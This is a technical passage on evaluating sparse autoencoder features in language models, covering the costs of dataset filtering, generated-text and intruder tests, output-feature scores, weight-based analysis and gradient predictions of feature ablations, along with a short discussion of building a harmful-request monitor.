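With dataset filtering, the researcher pays for each concept instead of each feature. Turner and colleagues had Claude read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for each concept, or about 20 million tokens. The instructions around each snippet bring the input to roughly 46 million tokens. If Claude writes 200 tokens of reasoning before each rating, the output is another 32 million. The total is about 21 dollars per concept with Haiku 5.5 and 410 dollars with Sonnet 5.5. Haiku 5.5 may give cruder ratings, since Turner and colleagues found that the small Claude 3 Haiku tended towards all-or-nothing scores.

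One set of ratings is enough to score every feature in the dictionary against that concept. But giving each of a million features its own concept would cost about 21 million dollars, even with Haiku 5.5. Tian and colleagues are therefore right that generated texts scale better across a whole dictionary, though someone interested in one concept can easily afford 21 dollars.

Paraphrase tests also spread their cost across many features. Writing Huang and colleagues' 300 paraphrases of up to 64 tokens with Haiku 5.5 would cost about a cent, and one run of the language model and SAE over them provides data on every feature active on the original texts.

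### What the user has at the end

Testing with generated texts gives the user a score and ten texts to read, but no description of the feature. The texts that fail to activate the feature are often more useful than the score. If the "resource" feature activated on all the new code but on none of the questions or warnings, the user could guess that it responds to code. The user can also check which other features were active on the failed texts. Tian and colleagues suggest using their method to study groups of features that together represent a concept with high sensitivity.

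Intruder detection and embedding scoring mostly give the user a score. A high score is evidence of a recognisable pattern, but the user still has to read the examples to identify it. Dataset filtering matches a feature to a named concept, ranks all the features for that concept and collects real passages that each feature missed.

A user can search for a written description or put it in a circuit diagram. This matters more as dictionaries grow, because reading the examples for a million features at one minute each would take over 16,000 hours, or about eight working years. Someone who already has a few harmful requests can find candidate features without descriptions by running the requests through the model and listing the active features. But that list may contain a hundred features per token, and descriptions make it much easier to narrow down.

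### Three users

A random sample of features is enough for comparing SAEs, because the user only needs average scores. If scores vary between features with a standard deviation of 0.2, 1,000 features from each of two SAEs give a standard error of $0.2\sqrt{2/1000} \approx 0.009$ for the difference in averages, enough to detect a gap of about 0.02. Generating texts for each sample would cost 27 cents with Haiku 5.5. For an SAE with a million features, the user would have to start with about 5,000 to have 1,000 left after filtering. Generated texts test whether features miss texts that resemble their examples (sensitivity), and intruder detection tests whether the examples have a clear pattern (recognisability). The user should run both, because wider dictionaries seem to do worse on sensitivity but better on recognisability. At these prices, longer examples and control texts are worth paying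 for too.

Someone building a monitor for harmful requests needs labelled examples, because generated texts cover only the kinds of request already among the feature's activating examples. The builder also needs to know the false alarm rate. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and the feature is active on 40 of them and on 0.1% of the harmless ones. The monitor would raise 40 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 26 would be correct.

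A random sample of ordinary traffic will contain few harmful requests, so the builder should add known ones, paraphrases of them and new ones written from a description, including indirect ones. The same labelled set can train a linear probe, and the builder should use the SAE feature only if it does better than the probe or has some other advantage. Probes did better than SAE features in the tests on first letters and on images.

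Someone exploring unknown features should start with descriptions, because there are too many features to read about each one and no list of concepts to match them against. EleutherAI recommends mapping features with cheap methods first and saving expensive ones, such as automated agents, for cases that need them. Features with a high intruder score and a bad description are worth examining further, since they may respond to a pattern that the describing model missed. Generated texts are worth adding for any feature the explorer plans to rely on.

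### What activates a feature and what it does

All these tests examine what activates a feature, and they reveal little about how the feature affects the model's output. EleutherAI describes a feature in a Pythia model that activates on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks with no visible pattern. But the feature's direction promotes "she", "her" and "herself" as the next token. A judge in intruder detection would probably do badly on this feature, although its effect is easy to state.

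Paulo and colleagues call this an output feature, and they built a score for such cases. They strengthen a feature while the model writes, then measure how much more probable a description becomes to a judge who reads the altered text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{description} \mid \text{altered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{description} \mid \text{normal text})\big].$$

If the probability rises from 1% to 5%, the score is $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$. Interventions are compared only at equal strength, because a strong enough one can make the model produce the same words every time, which is trivial to describe. This score had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. A researcher who discarded features with low fuzzing scores would therefore lose some whose effects are easy to describe.

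Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, go further and start from the weights instead of activating examples. Every token $v$ in the vocabulary has an embedding $e_v$, the vector that represents it when it enters the model, and an unembedding $u_v$, which the model uses to score it as the next token. For feature $i$, they compute

$$\text{input}_i(v) = w_i \cdot e_v, \qquad \text{output}_i(v) = \mathrm{Norm}(d_i) \cdot u_v,$$

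where $w_i$ holds the feature's encoder weights, $d_i$ is its direction and Norm is the model's final rescaling step. A high input score means that the token tends to switch the feature on, and a high output score means that the feature promotes the token. This requires no corpus and no language model as judge. For Gemma-2-2b, both calculations over the whole vocabulary take less computation per feature than the model needs to process a single token.

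Liu and Deng class a feature as semantic if its ten top tokens are similar in spelling and embedding and its scores are concentrated on few tokens. On average, 24% of features in Gemma-2-2b and 26% in Gemma-2-9b passed on the output side. Liu and Deng set the cut-offs so that half the features in one layer would pass each criterion, and the percentages depend heavily on those cut-offs, so the differences between layers are more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share that passed on the output side rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last, while the share on the input side started high and fell to almost nothing after the first third of the network.

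They then checked the predictions by setting features to zero. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than removing a matched non-semantic one. However, they ran each check on the prompt that activated the feature most strongly, so it needed activation data after all. The effects may also be smaller at ordinary strengths. They also found features that influence attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier ones. These features don't have to match any recognisable token.

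The weight-based method can't replace the other tests because it doesn't estimate how often a feature activates on relevant text. A feature for harmful requests also probably wouldn't match any small set of tokens. Liu and Deng describe the two approaches as addressing different parts of the same question.

Activation data can also mislead researchers about which features to change. In an example from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026), Gemma-2-9b continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 34.9%. The researchers ranked features by how closely their activity was associated with the model's answers. Removing the top feature barely changed the probability, but removing the 23rd, which had been lowering the probability, raised it to 40.3%.

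They chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but their aggregate results point the same way. A better prediction comes from the gradient $g$, which measures how the output responds to small changes in the activation vector. Removing feature $i$ at one token subtracts $f_i d_i$ from that vector, so the predicted change in the output is $-f_i\,(d_i \cdot g)$. One backward pass through the model gives $g$ for a prompt, and with it a prediction for every feature. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, these predictions had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases where the removal had an effect. Predictions from linear probes had the right sign in only 17% to 35%. (That is worse than a coin toss, probably in part because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a feature that is active only earlier in the prompt.)

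More activation data wouldn't fully solve the problem. Guo and colleagues prove that two networks can give identical outputs on every text in a corpus and still respond differently to an intervention that moves the activation vector in a direction no text does.

Some features may not have a single effect to describe. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and found that few features changed Gemma-2-2b's output in one consistent direction. In one task, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a word sequence and copy the word that followed it. A feature that helps with copying promotes a different word each time, so no fixed list of promoted tokens would capture what it does. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects, but these usually still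 varied in several directions.

Someone building a monitor can mostly ignore this gap, because a monitor only reads the feature. Steering a model or drawing a circuit diagram also requires testing interventions in more than one context. Someone exploring a model's features can at least list the tokens each feature promotes next to its activating examples, which takes almost no compute. When EleutherAI gave Llama 3 70B this list for the pronoun feature, the model identified the focus on female pronouns that it had missed in the examples.
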